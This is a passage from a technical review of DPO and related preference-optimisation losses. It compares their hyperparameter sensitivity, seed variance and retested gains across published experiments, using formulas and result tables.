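A larger model was also fairly tolerant of different settings in a test that again required no writing. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B to recognise the better of two answers based on retrieved documents. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.2, the learning rate from 5 to 100 millionths and the number of passes from one to three. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model and usually needs higher learning rates. Accuracy was 56.8% before training and between 69.4% and 73.7% after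 it, so even the worst setting kept most of the gain. The test had only 373 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. They also changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their best values, so they never combined a high learning rate with a low β, where Adam would move the model furthest from its starting point.

*DiffCoT* (2026), which uses a DPO loss to train step-by-step reasoning, measured the accuracy of what models write, using two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.2 lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. These values span a narrow range around a setting that already worked, and the tests didn't vary the learning rate.

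Much of the apparent disagreement between studies therefore comes from what each one measured and how far its settings were from good ones. For example, when Mahadik and colleagues trained the smallest of their Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, its scores on fixed tests varied much less between settings than its chat scores did. A developer who looked only at the fixed tests might have concluded that the settings barely mattered.

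### Published recipes

According to Lambert, the slow search for workable DPO settings ended in autumn 2023 with models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. *OLMo* (2024) used the Tülu 2 recipe: a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.1 and three passes through the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used the same learning rate and β, with two passes and batches of 32. In 2024, Yan and colleagues described β as the setting DPO is most sensitive to and the learning rate as less important. The Qwen3 grids don't settle which matters more, because they covered a much narrower range of β than of learning rates.

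Groups that retuned the learning rate for each model often moved away from the standard value. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) settled on 1e-7 for a Mistral model and 3e-7 for Llama and OLMo models of similar size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Tülu 3, whose recipe was designed for Llama 3.1. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 shared much of their method, so the starting model alone may explain much of the difference.

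Tülu 3 also recommended dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which tuned both settings around published defaults. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses this version of the loss, with one pass through the data and batches of 128:

| Model | Learning rate (millionths) | β |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 0.08 | 5 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | 0.07 | 5 |
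| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 1.0 | 5 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models share an architecture and a value of β, but they were trained with learning rates more than twelve times apart. Only one of them writes out long reasoning before it answers. The Olmo team kept β fixed and tuned the learning rate together with the number of preference pairs. With more training, performance rose to a peak that depended on the task, then fell.

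The β values of 5 and 0.1 are on different scales because the 5 is divided by the answer's length in tokens. For answers of 500 tokens, the effective β is 0.01, the value that most often gave the best result in the Qwen3 grids. For answers of 5,000 tokens, it is 0.001.

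## Do margins, length normalisation and adaptive β make tuning easier?

β is hard to carry over from one recipe to another partly because DPO applies it to a sum over tokens, so its effect depends on how long the answers are. Dividing by length, as Olmo 3 does, removes much of that dependence. Other methods add a margin by which the preferred answer should win, or let β vary during training. They all aim to make results less sensitive to settings. But several bring new settings of their own, and for most of them only their authors have tested how much those settings matter.

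### Length normalisation

Suppose a model gives every token in two answers a log-probability of −0.5 (a probability of about 61%). The total log-probability is then −50 for a 100-token answer and −200 for a 400-token answer. If a loss compared these totals directly and the longer answer was the preferred one, the preferred answer would start with a total 150 lower. To match the shorter answer's total without changing that answer, the model would have to raise the probability of each token in the longer answer to 88%. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) warn in *SimPO* that this inflates the probability of long text and can ruin the model's writing. When they trained Mistral 7B with such a loss, it produced long, repetitive answers.

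DPO avoids the starting deficit because it uses only changes from the reference model, but it still sums those changes over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred 400-token answer by 0.05 per token and lowers that of the 100-token answer by the same amount per token. The log-ratio gap is then 20 + 5 = 25, and at β = 0.1 the weight on the pair's gradient is 0.08. If both answers had been 100 tokens long, the same changes per token would have given a gap of 10 and a weight of 0.27. With the same β, the weight therefore shrinks sooner for long answers than for short ones.

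Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, divide each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens, $|y|$, and call the result LN-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,h_{\mathrm{LN}})\big], \qquad h_{\mathrm{LN}} = \frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO subtracts $\Delta_l$ from $\Delta_w$ without dividing either by answer length. In both examples the normalised gap $h_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is 0.1, and each answer contributes half of it.

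LN-DPO has the same number of settings as DPO, but its β has to be divided by the answer length to compare it with DPO's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) does the reverse, multiplying a DPO β of 0.05 by a dataset's median answer length of 364.5 tokens to get an LN-DPO β of 18.2. Ahrabian and colleagues got most of their best LN-DPO models with β between 1 and 2, and Olmo 3, which also normalises by length, used 5. Length normalisation makes β mean the same thing for every pair in a dataset, but practitioners still have to choose its value.

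### SimPO's target margin

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, also averages over tokens but drops the reference model. Writing $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad a = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

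The new setting γ is a target margin. The weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l))$, which drops to one half when the per-token gap $a_w - a_l$ reaches γ/β. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* gives defaults of β = 2 and γ = 1, so the weight reaches one half at a gap of 0.5, when the preferred answer's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

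| β | γ | Target gap, γ/β | Weight at gap 0 | Weight at gap 0.5 | Weight at gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Doubling β alone halves the target gap. Doubling both β and γ leaves the gap unchanged but makes the weight fall off more steeply on either side of it. It therefore makes little sense to tune one without the other.

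γ is a softer target than IPO's, because SimPO never pulls back a pair that has overshot. γ only delays the point at which the push fades.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on two Mistral 7B models and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, tuning both methods. On AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for length, SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 points. They also removed each ingredient in turn:

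| Length-adjusted win rate | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Length normalisation mattered more than the margin in SimPO. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO, while setting the margin γ to zero lowered the instruct model's score by only 1.2 points. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, preference accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred answers became less likely.

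SimPO has one more hyperparameter than DPO, and the SimPO paper describes tuning as crucial for both methods. It recommends β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but reports that β = 10 worked better for Llama 3 Instruct.

Dropping the reference model saves memory and time. It also means that a positive gap guarantees that the model assigns the preferred answer a higher likelihood per token. DPO doesn't guarantee this. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO had ordered correctly by its own measure, the preferred answer was less likely per token than the rejected one. But nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues relied on a low learning rate and varied data to limit drift, and saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss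 while its writing degenerates.

LN-DPO can be seen as SimPO with a separate target for each pair, set by the reference model:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{pair}} = \beta\left(\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

If a label is wrong and the reference model ranked the two responses correctly, this target is negative, so training pushes the model less strongly towards the wrong ranking. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO may therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels, but they didn't test this on noisy data. Training also pushes just as weakly when the label is right and the reference model was wrong, even though the model has the most to learn from those pairs.

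### The Phi-3 test

People usually compare the best run of a new method with the best run, or even the default run, of an old one. Ahrabian and colleagues asked what someone who can do only a few runs should expect. They trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on a dataset about safety and helpfulness. They then tested the trained models on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and scored the answers with an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For each method, they varied the learning rate from 1 to 20 millionths, trained for one or three passes over the data, and tried several values of the method's own settings. The project took about 86,000 GPU hours, or nearly ten years on a single GPU.

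At their best, the three methods were close:

| Best run | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55 | 41 | 44 |

The methods differed more when the settings were less than ideal. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared each method's run at the 75th percentile, which does better than three quarters of that method's runs. They report that DPO dropped sharply from its best run to this one, while LN-DPO and SimPO dropped less. DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time when both methods had their best settings, and 44.3% of the time at the 75th percentile. This 3-point change understates how far DPO fell, because SimPO's model had got worse too. Across the whole grid, LN-DPO and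 SimPO had better average scores than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model.

The choice of grid may explain part of DPO's disadvantage. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while LN-DPO's ranged from 1 to 3.5 and SimPO's from 1 to 2.5. For answers of 120 tokens, LN-DPO's range corresponds to DPO values between about 0.008 and 0.03, so LN-DPO was never run near the equivalent of β = 0.3 or 0.5, where DPO moves least from its reference. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened the ranges until performance levelled off or became extremely variable. That is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't make the ranges comparable. SimPO also had 24 combinations of β and γ, against five values of β for DPO, so its best result was more likely to be high by chance.

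They recommend starting with SimPO, with β at 1 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2. None of them had worked on SimPO, so this is useful independent support for it, though they had proposed LN-DPO themselves. Good settings were easy to find in this one experiment, but they differed from those Meng and colleagues found. Their advice implies a target gap of 0.8 to 1.2 per token, compared with 0.2 to 0.75 for Meng and colleagues. SimPO's ranking against other methods can also reverse between model sizes, as the next section shows.

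Ahrabian and colleagues prefer LN-DPO when keeping the model's other abilities matters, because SimPO has no reference model to limit drift. In their best runs, models trained with SimPO drifted slightly further than those trained with LN-DPO, but less than those trained with DPO. They left testing whether drift lowers scores on unrelated benchmarks to future work.

### ξ-DPO and margins read from the data

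Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026, *ξ-DPO*) argue that SimPO is hard to tune because β both scales the gradient and determines which pairs still contribute to it. With γ = 0, raising β from 2 to 4 increases the gradient weight from 1.5 to 3.5 for a pair with a gap of −0.5, but reduces it from 0.24 to 0.07 for a pair with a gap of 1. The net effect depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

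They also argue that γ's effect depends on the data. Using SimPO, they trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs of similar quality ("low-gap" data) and on pairs of clearly different quality ("high-gap" data):

| Data | β | Win rate, γ = 6 | Win rate, γ = 3 | Win rate, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

The low-gap data look far more sensitive to γ, but β differed as well. With β = 2, a γ of 6 sets a target gap of 3 per token, which would make the preferred answer's tokens about 20 times as probable as the rejected answer's. With β = 10, the same γ sets a target of only 0.6. The collapse to 3.2% may therefore have more to do with an unrealistically large target than with the kind of data. The experiment still illustrates why a value of γ means little without the value of β.

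ξ-DPO replaces both settings with one. It divides the gap by the combined size of the two average log-probabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - \rho)^2\big]$$

Multiplying both averages by β would leave the ratio ρ unchanged, so β cancels out. For example, averages of −0.6 and −0.9 give the same ratio, 0.2, as averages of −0.2 and −0.3. Since log-probabilities are never positive, ρ always lies between −1 and 1. The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair that has passed the target ξ has almost no further effect on training. A plain squared loss like IPO's would instead push the pair's ratio back towards ξ. Without LeakyReLU, the length-adjusted win rate of one Llama 3 model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

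Fan and colleagues choose ξ by computing ρ for every training pair with the starting model and taking a high percentile, the 95th for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO beat their SimPO results by 1.9 to 3.3 points across four combinations of model and dataset. It also beat AlphaDPO, a version of SimPO that adapts γ to each pair, in three of the four. AlphaDPO brings back the reference model and adds another setting, so ξ-DPO is simpler to set up. SimPER, which has neither β nor γ, scored 24.3% in their test on Mistral 7B, against 33.2% for ξ-DPO.

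Small changes in the percentile hardly mattered. Win rates stayed within about a point between the 90th and 95th percentiles on low-gap data, and between the 97th and 99.9th on high-gap data. Using the high-gap rule on low-gap data, however, cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the 24.0% of the model before preference training. So everything depends on classifying the dataset correctly, and the ratios themselves don't reveal the class:

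| Training data | Class | 95th percentile of ρ | 99th percentile of ρ | ξ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, weaker reward model | High-gap | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3, stronger reward model | Low-gap | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | High-gap | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | Low-gap | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The two Llama 3 datasets have almost the same distribution of ratios, yet their targets are 0.35 and 0.90. Fan and colleagues classify a dataset by the reward model that labelled it, on the theory that a strong reward model can rank answers of similar quality, while a weak one can do so only when the difference is obvious. It is unclear how to classify datasets labelled by humans or by a reward model of middling strength. ξ-DPO removes one of SimPO's two settings and turns the other into a choice between two classes, which simplifies tuning if one knows the class. The learning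 rate still has to be set, and Fan and colleagues used a different one for each model family. Nobody else has yet published a test of how sensitive ξ-DPO is.

### β-DPO: changing β from batch to batch

A single β may also be a poor compromise if a dataset mixes different kinds of pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same group that wrote Dr. DPO, tested this in *β-DPO* on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used the original pairs as low-gap data. To widen the gap in quality, they replaced each rejected answer with one written by a small SFT model. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, Pythia-1.4B's win rate fell from about 42% to 33% on the original pairs. On the high-gap pairs it rose from 7% to 31%, in figures that Fan and colleagues reprint. One explanation is that obvious differences are easy to learn, so at a low β the model keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart long after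 it has stopped learning anything useful.

β-DPO therefore raises β when a batch has larger reward margins than usual:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{m} - m_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the ordinary β, $\bar{m}$ is the batch's average reward margin, calculated with $\beta_0$, and $m_0$ is a running average over earlier batches. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly β responds. β-DPO also trains on only 80% of each batch, sampled at random with a preference for pairs whose margins are close to $m_0$. A pair two standard deviations from $m_0$ is about 14% as likely to be picked in a given draw as a pair at $m_0$. This removes some mislabelled pairs, which tend to have very negative margins, and some pairs the model has already learned.

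Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, β-DPO, which sets β once per batch, won 34.9%, and the version with a β for every pair won 16.8%. Much of the difference comes from averaging margins over the batch, which keeps β steadier. Suppose margins have a standard deviation of 1, α is 0.6 and $\beta_0$ is 0.1. A pair one standard deviation from the average would get a β of 0.04 or 0.16. The average of a batch of 64 varies only an eighth as much, so β usually stays between about 0.09 and 0.11.

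In Wu and colleagues' tests on dialogue data, β-DPO beat DPO by 4 to 6 points with three sizes of Pythia. On AlpacaEval 2, it gained 2 to 3 points in length-adjusted win rate with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, although Mistral's unadjusted win rate fell by about a point. β-DPO still requires choosing $\beta_0$ and adds three more settings: α, the share of pairs to keep, and the speed of the running averages. Wu and colleagues report that the share of pairs kept has little effect.

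Khorasani and colleagues later ran β-DPO on HelpSteer3, where it won only about 25% of comparisons with DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 9% on an 8-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. But their version puts the raw log-ratio gap into the formula where Wu and colleagues use the gap multiplied by $\beta_0$. With $\beta_0$ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, β then responds to the gap 20 times as strongly as it should, as if α were 4. A batch whose average gap was only 5 below the running average would push β down to the floor of 0.001. The result shows that an adaptive β can perform very badly when its scale is wrong, but it isn't a fair test of the published method.

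The same experiments included γ-PO, which adapts a target margin to each pair. It differed little from DPO, with win rates between 47% and 55% in four comparisons. Only the highest, 54.6% for the smaller model on 800 prompts, had a 95% interval that excluded 50%. A small effect is unsurprising because the base margin chosen in a small search was 0.02, which is too low to change the loss much.

### Margins scaled by uncertainty

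The methods so far use the model's own probabilities to judge how far apart two answers should be. HelpSteer3 records what people thought, with a strength from 1 to 3 for each preference. Khorasani and colleagues turn this into a margin and also divide by a learned scale $q$, which depends on the prompt and lies between 0.5 and 2. In the version that worked best, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

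$$\frac{\beta\,h_{\mathrm{LN}} - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

where $h_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is the length-normalised gap from LN-DPO, $k$ is the strength and τ converts strength into a margin. Suppose $\beta h_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is 3, the strength is 2 and τ is 1. The pair has passed its target by 1. If $q$ is 2, the loss treats this as 0.5, so it reacts less sharply to prompts with a high scale but leaves the target at 2. Another version divides only the gap by $q$. The same pair then scores 3/2 − 2 = −0.5, because doubling $q$ has doubled the gap it needs.

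Most prompts have only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate a scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt's scale can be worked out only if it has several comparisons whose margins cannot all be explained by giving each answer a fixed score. Excluding pairs that compare an answer with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 meet this condition. They therefore train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure the gaps each pilot gives on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict a scale from the prompt. They caution that this scale may reflect the pilots' errors as well as human uncertainty.

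| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts | Length-adjusted AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50% | 50% | 16.4% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Strength margins, $q$ fixed at 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Strength margins, learned $q$ | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The learned scale seems to add something beyond length normalisation and strength margins. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, it beat the fixed scale 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The interval reflects variation from the choice of prompts but not from the seed, and these results come from one seed. The fitting procedure was not very sensitive to two of its constraints on $q$, since dropping them changed the 800-prompt win rate by less than a point. No one besides its authors has tested the method so far.

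It is the most demanding of these methods to set up. It needs strength labels, a value for τ, limits and a penalty for the scale, and the pilot runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the pilots took 1,133 training steps and the final model took 150. The pilot steps would cover seven more DPO runs, nearly enough for a grid of three learning rates and three values of β. Khorasani and colleagues did not retune their baselines exhaustively, and DPO does not appear in their published search. A comparison using the same total number of training steps for each method would give DPO those extra runs.

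## How much do results vary with the seed, and which claimed improvements survive retesting?

Many of the improvements described so far are two or three points, and some, such as the gain from uncertainty-scaled margins, were measured with only one seed. Changing only the seed can move a score by that much. When researchers have compared DPO with related methods on the same data and tuned them all equally, most of the gaps have shrunk to a size that chance could explain. A few improvements have survived retesting, though the retests have flaws too.

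### A bug that hid the effect of the seed

In DPO, the seed mainly determines the order of the training pairs. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the only random starting values are in any matrices that LoRA adds. The order matters because each update changes the reward margins of all later pairs, and therefore their gradient weights.

When several GPUs train one model, they need a shared data order so that each can take different pairs. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, DistributedSampler shuffles the data for this purpose. It has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer changes it.

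Xiaoyi Li, the author of *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, set a seed for each run but didn't pass it to the sampler. Every run therefore used the same order, and almost nothing else in training was random. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with each of three seeds. That looks like perfect stability, but Li had in effect trained the same model three times. After finding the bug, Li retrained five methods with seeds that worked:

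| Method | With the bug | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean of the three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 54.4% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.2% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

Ranking the methods by average score gave the original order, but a single run per method could have given a different one. KTO beat DPO by 2 points on average, yet KTO's worst run scored below DPO's best. All five original scores were higher than the new averages, by 2.1 points for DPO and 4.8 for SimPO, so the original order may have been due to luck.

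Li suspects that the bug affects other studies. Two runs with different seeds are enough to check for it. If their training losses match to the last digit, the seed is having no effect.

### How large is the spread?

Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points for DPO across the three working seeds, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. The usual formula for a small sample divides by one less than the number of runs and gives 0.75 points.

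For a 3-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points and suggests that DPO may become less stable as models grow. But the standard deviation comes from only two scores, 16.45% and 12.43%, and the higher one is identical to the score from before the bug was fixed, so it may be the old run. Before preference training, the model gave the right number 62.9% of the time, but only 10.7% of its answers were both right and in the required form. The 4-point difference between the two runs could therefore reflect formatting more than mathematical ability.

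Estimates differ even for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The five-seed experiment mentioned earlier gave DPO a standard deviation of 2.27 points, about three times the figure from three seeds. Three or five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 4.7 points for the three runs and 1.4 to 6.5 for the five, so both experiments are compatible with a true standard deviation of 2 points.

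Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, found much less variation relative to the size of the effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations, first with SFT and then with DPO. On a scale from 0 to 1, DPO improved recovery of the text's main point by 0.089 (standard deviation 0.010 over five seeds) and recovery of details by 0.070 (standard deviation 0.009). Both gains are about eight or nine times their standard deviation. They compared DPO with SFT within each seed, which removes some of the variation that the two stages share, and averaged over six kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the gain was smaller and depended more on the seed.

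*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that DPO generally made results depend less on the seed, but it tested this on survey questions with two to five possible answers. DPO made the models very confident in their choices, so a small difference between runs would rarely have changed an answer. Small differences have many more chances to change a long chat reply or a worked solution.

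### Development seeds and fresh seeds

A researcher who develops a method on one seed tends to keep the changes that help on that seed. Some of these changes help only by luck, and their gains disappear with a new seed.

*Learning Where It Matters* reports enough runs to show how much results vary with the seed. GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins, was developed using seed 42. GAPO and SimPO were then each trained on Mistral 7B with three new seeds and the same settings. The table gives their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

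| Method | Development seed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean of fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 30.4% | 30.9% | 33.0% | 31.4% |
| GAPO | 35.7% | 33.9% | 34.3% | 35.3% | 34.5% |
| GAPO's lead | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

GAPO scored higher on the development seed than on any of the three fresh seeds, by an average of 1.2 points. SimPO's development score was also 0.7 points above its fresh average, so GAPO's lead shrank by only half a point. On the fresh seeds, GAPO's worst run beat SimPO's best. This is better evidence than most new methods have, though it comes from the group that proposed GAPO.

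GAPO also takes about twice as long per step. When the authors trained SimPO for two passes to match GAPO's training time, SimPO's score rose to 33.0% and GAPO's lead on the development seed fell to 2.7 points. The paper's main results also show GAPO 8.9 points ahead of DPO, but the authors didn't rerun DPO with fresh seeds. The scores for DPO (26.8%) and SimPO (32.1%) both match those that Meng and colleagues published for the same model, so they may have been copied.

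### Twenty variants of DPO

Li used the five-seed experiment to test whether any DPO variant improves on the original. The training pairs came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and everything except the loss stayed the same. Testing 20 losses with five seeds each took 100 runs.

Making nineteen comparisons with DPO makes it more likely that at least one will produce an apparent winner by chance. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.0026. The table shows some of the results.

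| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

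No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains of about 1 point, and recommends plain DPO.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.27 points, a variant would have to lead DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true advantage would have to be nearly 8 points. A variant that was really 4 points better would pass only about one time in six. The paper says the design had 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, which it equates with 0.8 standard deviations, but 1 point is only 0.44 of DPO's standard deviation. Even for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, five runs per method give about 20% power before any correction.

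ORPO and DPO-Positive may therefore be real improvements on this task. If all the methods were equally good and varied as much as DPO, the highest-scoring of the 19 would typically beat DPO by about 1.9 points by chance. ORPO's lead was twice that. A plausible explanation is that both methods counteract likelihood displacement, which is most worrying in mathematics. ORPO does this through its SFT term, and DPO-Positive by penalising a fall in the preferred answer's probability. But such an explanation is easy to find after seeing 20 results, and testing it would take a new experiment.

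The seed bug may have affected this experiment too. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which the paper attributes to the sampler. Yet accuracy varied across seeds for every loss. Five identical models should have given identical answers, because the evaluation always chose the most likely next token. The paper doesn't explain this or name the 12 losses, so it is unclear how much of the 2.27 points comes from the seed.

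The SimPO result is the only significant difference among the 19 comparisons, but it is little evidence of how SimPO performs as people normally use it. Li says that each variant used its published default settings, but the paper lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. Li's values set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability per token, at which the preferred answer's tokens would on average be about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. With these values, the weight on a pair's gradient falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as the gap grows from 0 to 1, whereas with β = 2 and γ = 1 it more than halves.

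### SimPO's move from worst to best

With the same settings, SimPO had the lowest score of the preference methods at three model sizes and the highest at the fourth. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where the strict score counts only correct answers in the required format and the flexible score also accepts the correct number in other formats.

| Method | 0.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, strict | 3 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
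|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not tested | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The reversal depends on the scoring rule, although Li calls it complete and attributes it to model size. With flexible scoring, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO comes fourth of five. SimPO's strict score is higher than its flexible score, which Li takes as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. This can also happen when a model gives the right answer in the required form and then writes other numbers.

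SimPO beats DPO by only 2 points on the strict score. The 7-billion-parameter runs came before Li fixed the bug, and both seeds gave the same scores, so there is in effect one run per method. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Seeds add further variation, so SimPO's first place could easily be luck. Its 9-point lead over SFT on the strict score is much harder to explain by luck.

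Li also used LoRA for the largest model, but trained all the parameters of the smaller ones. To check whether that mattered, Li retrained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA and got similar scores: 18.0% for SFT, 16.0% for DPO and 6.9% for SimPO. The SFT and SimPO scores match those from the original full-parameter runs to two decimal places, which would be surprising for separately trained models. The learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ is also low for LoRA, so the 7-billion-parameter comparison may favour losses that change a model quickly over those that eventually give the best results.

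Differences between methods almost disappeared on tests other than GSM8K, the source of the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a reinforcement learning method differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by at most 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points. So a result on the training task doesn't show which method is better in general.

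### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Li didn't tune the methods. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight of them over a common range of settings, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They ran SFT before every method, including ORPO and the similar ASFT, which normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage.

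The methods differ in whether they compare the two answers in a pair. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. A pointwise loss rewards a high score for the preferred answer and a low score for the rejected one separately. APO-Zero, for example, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}Zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$$

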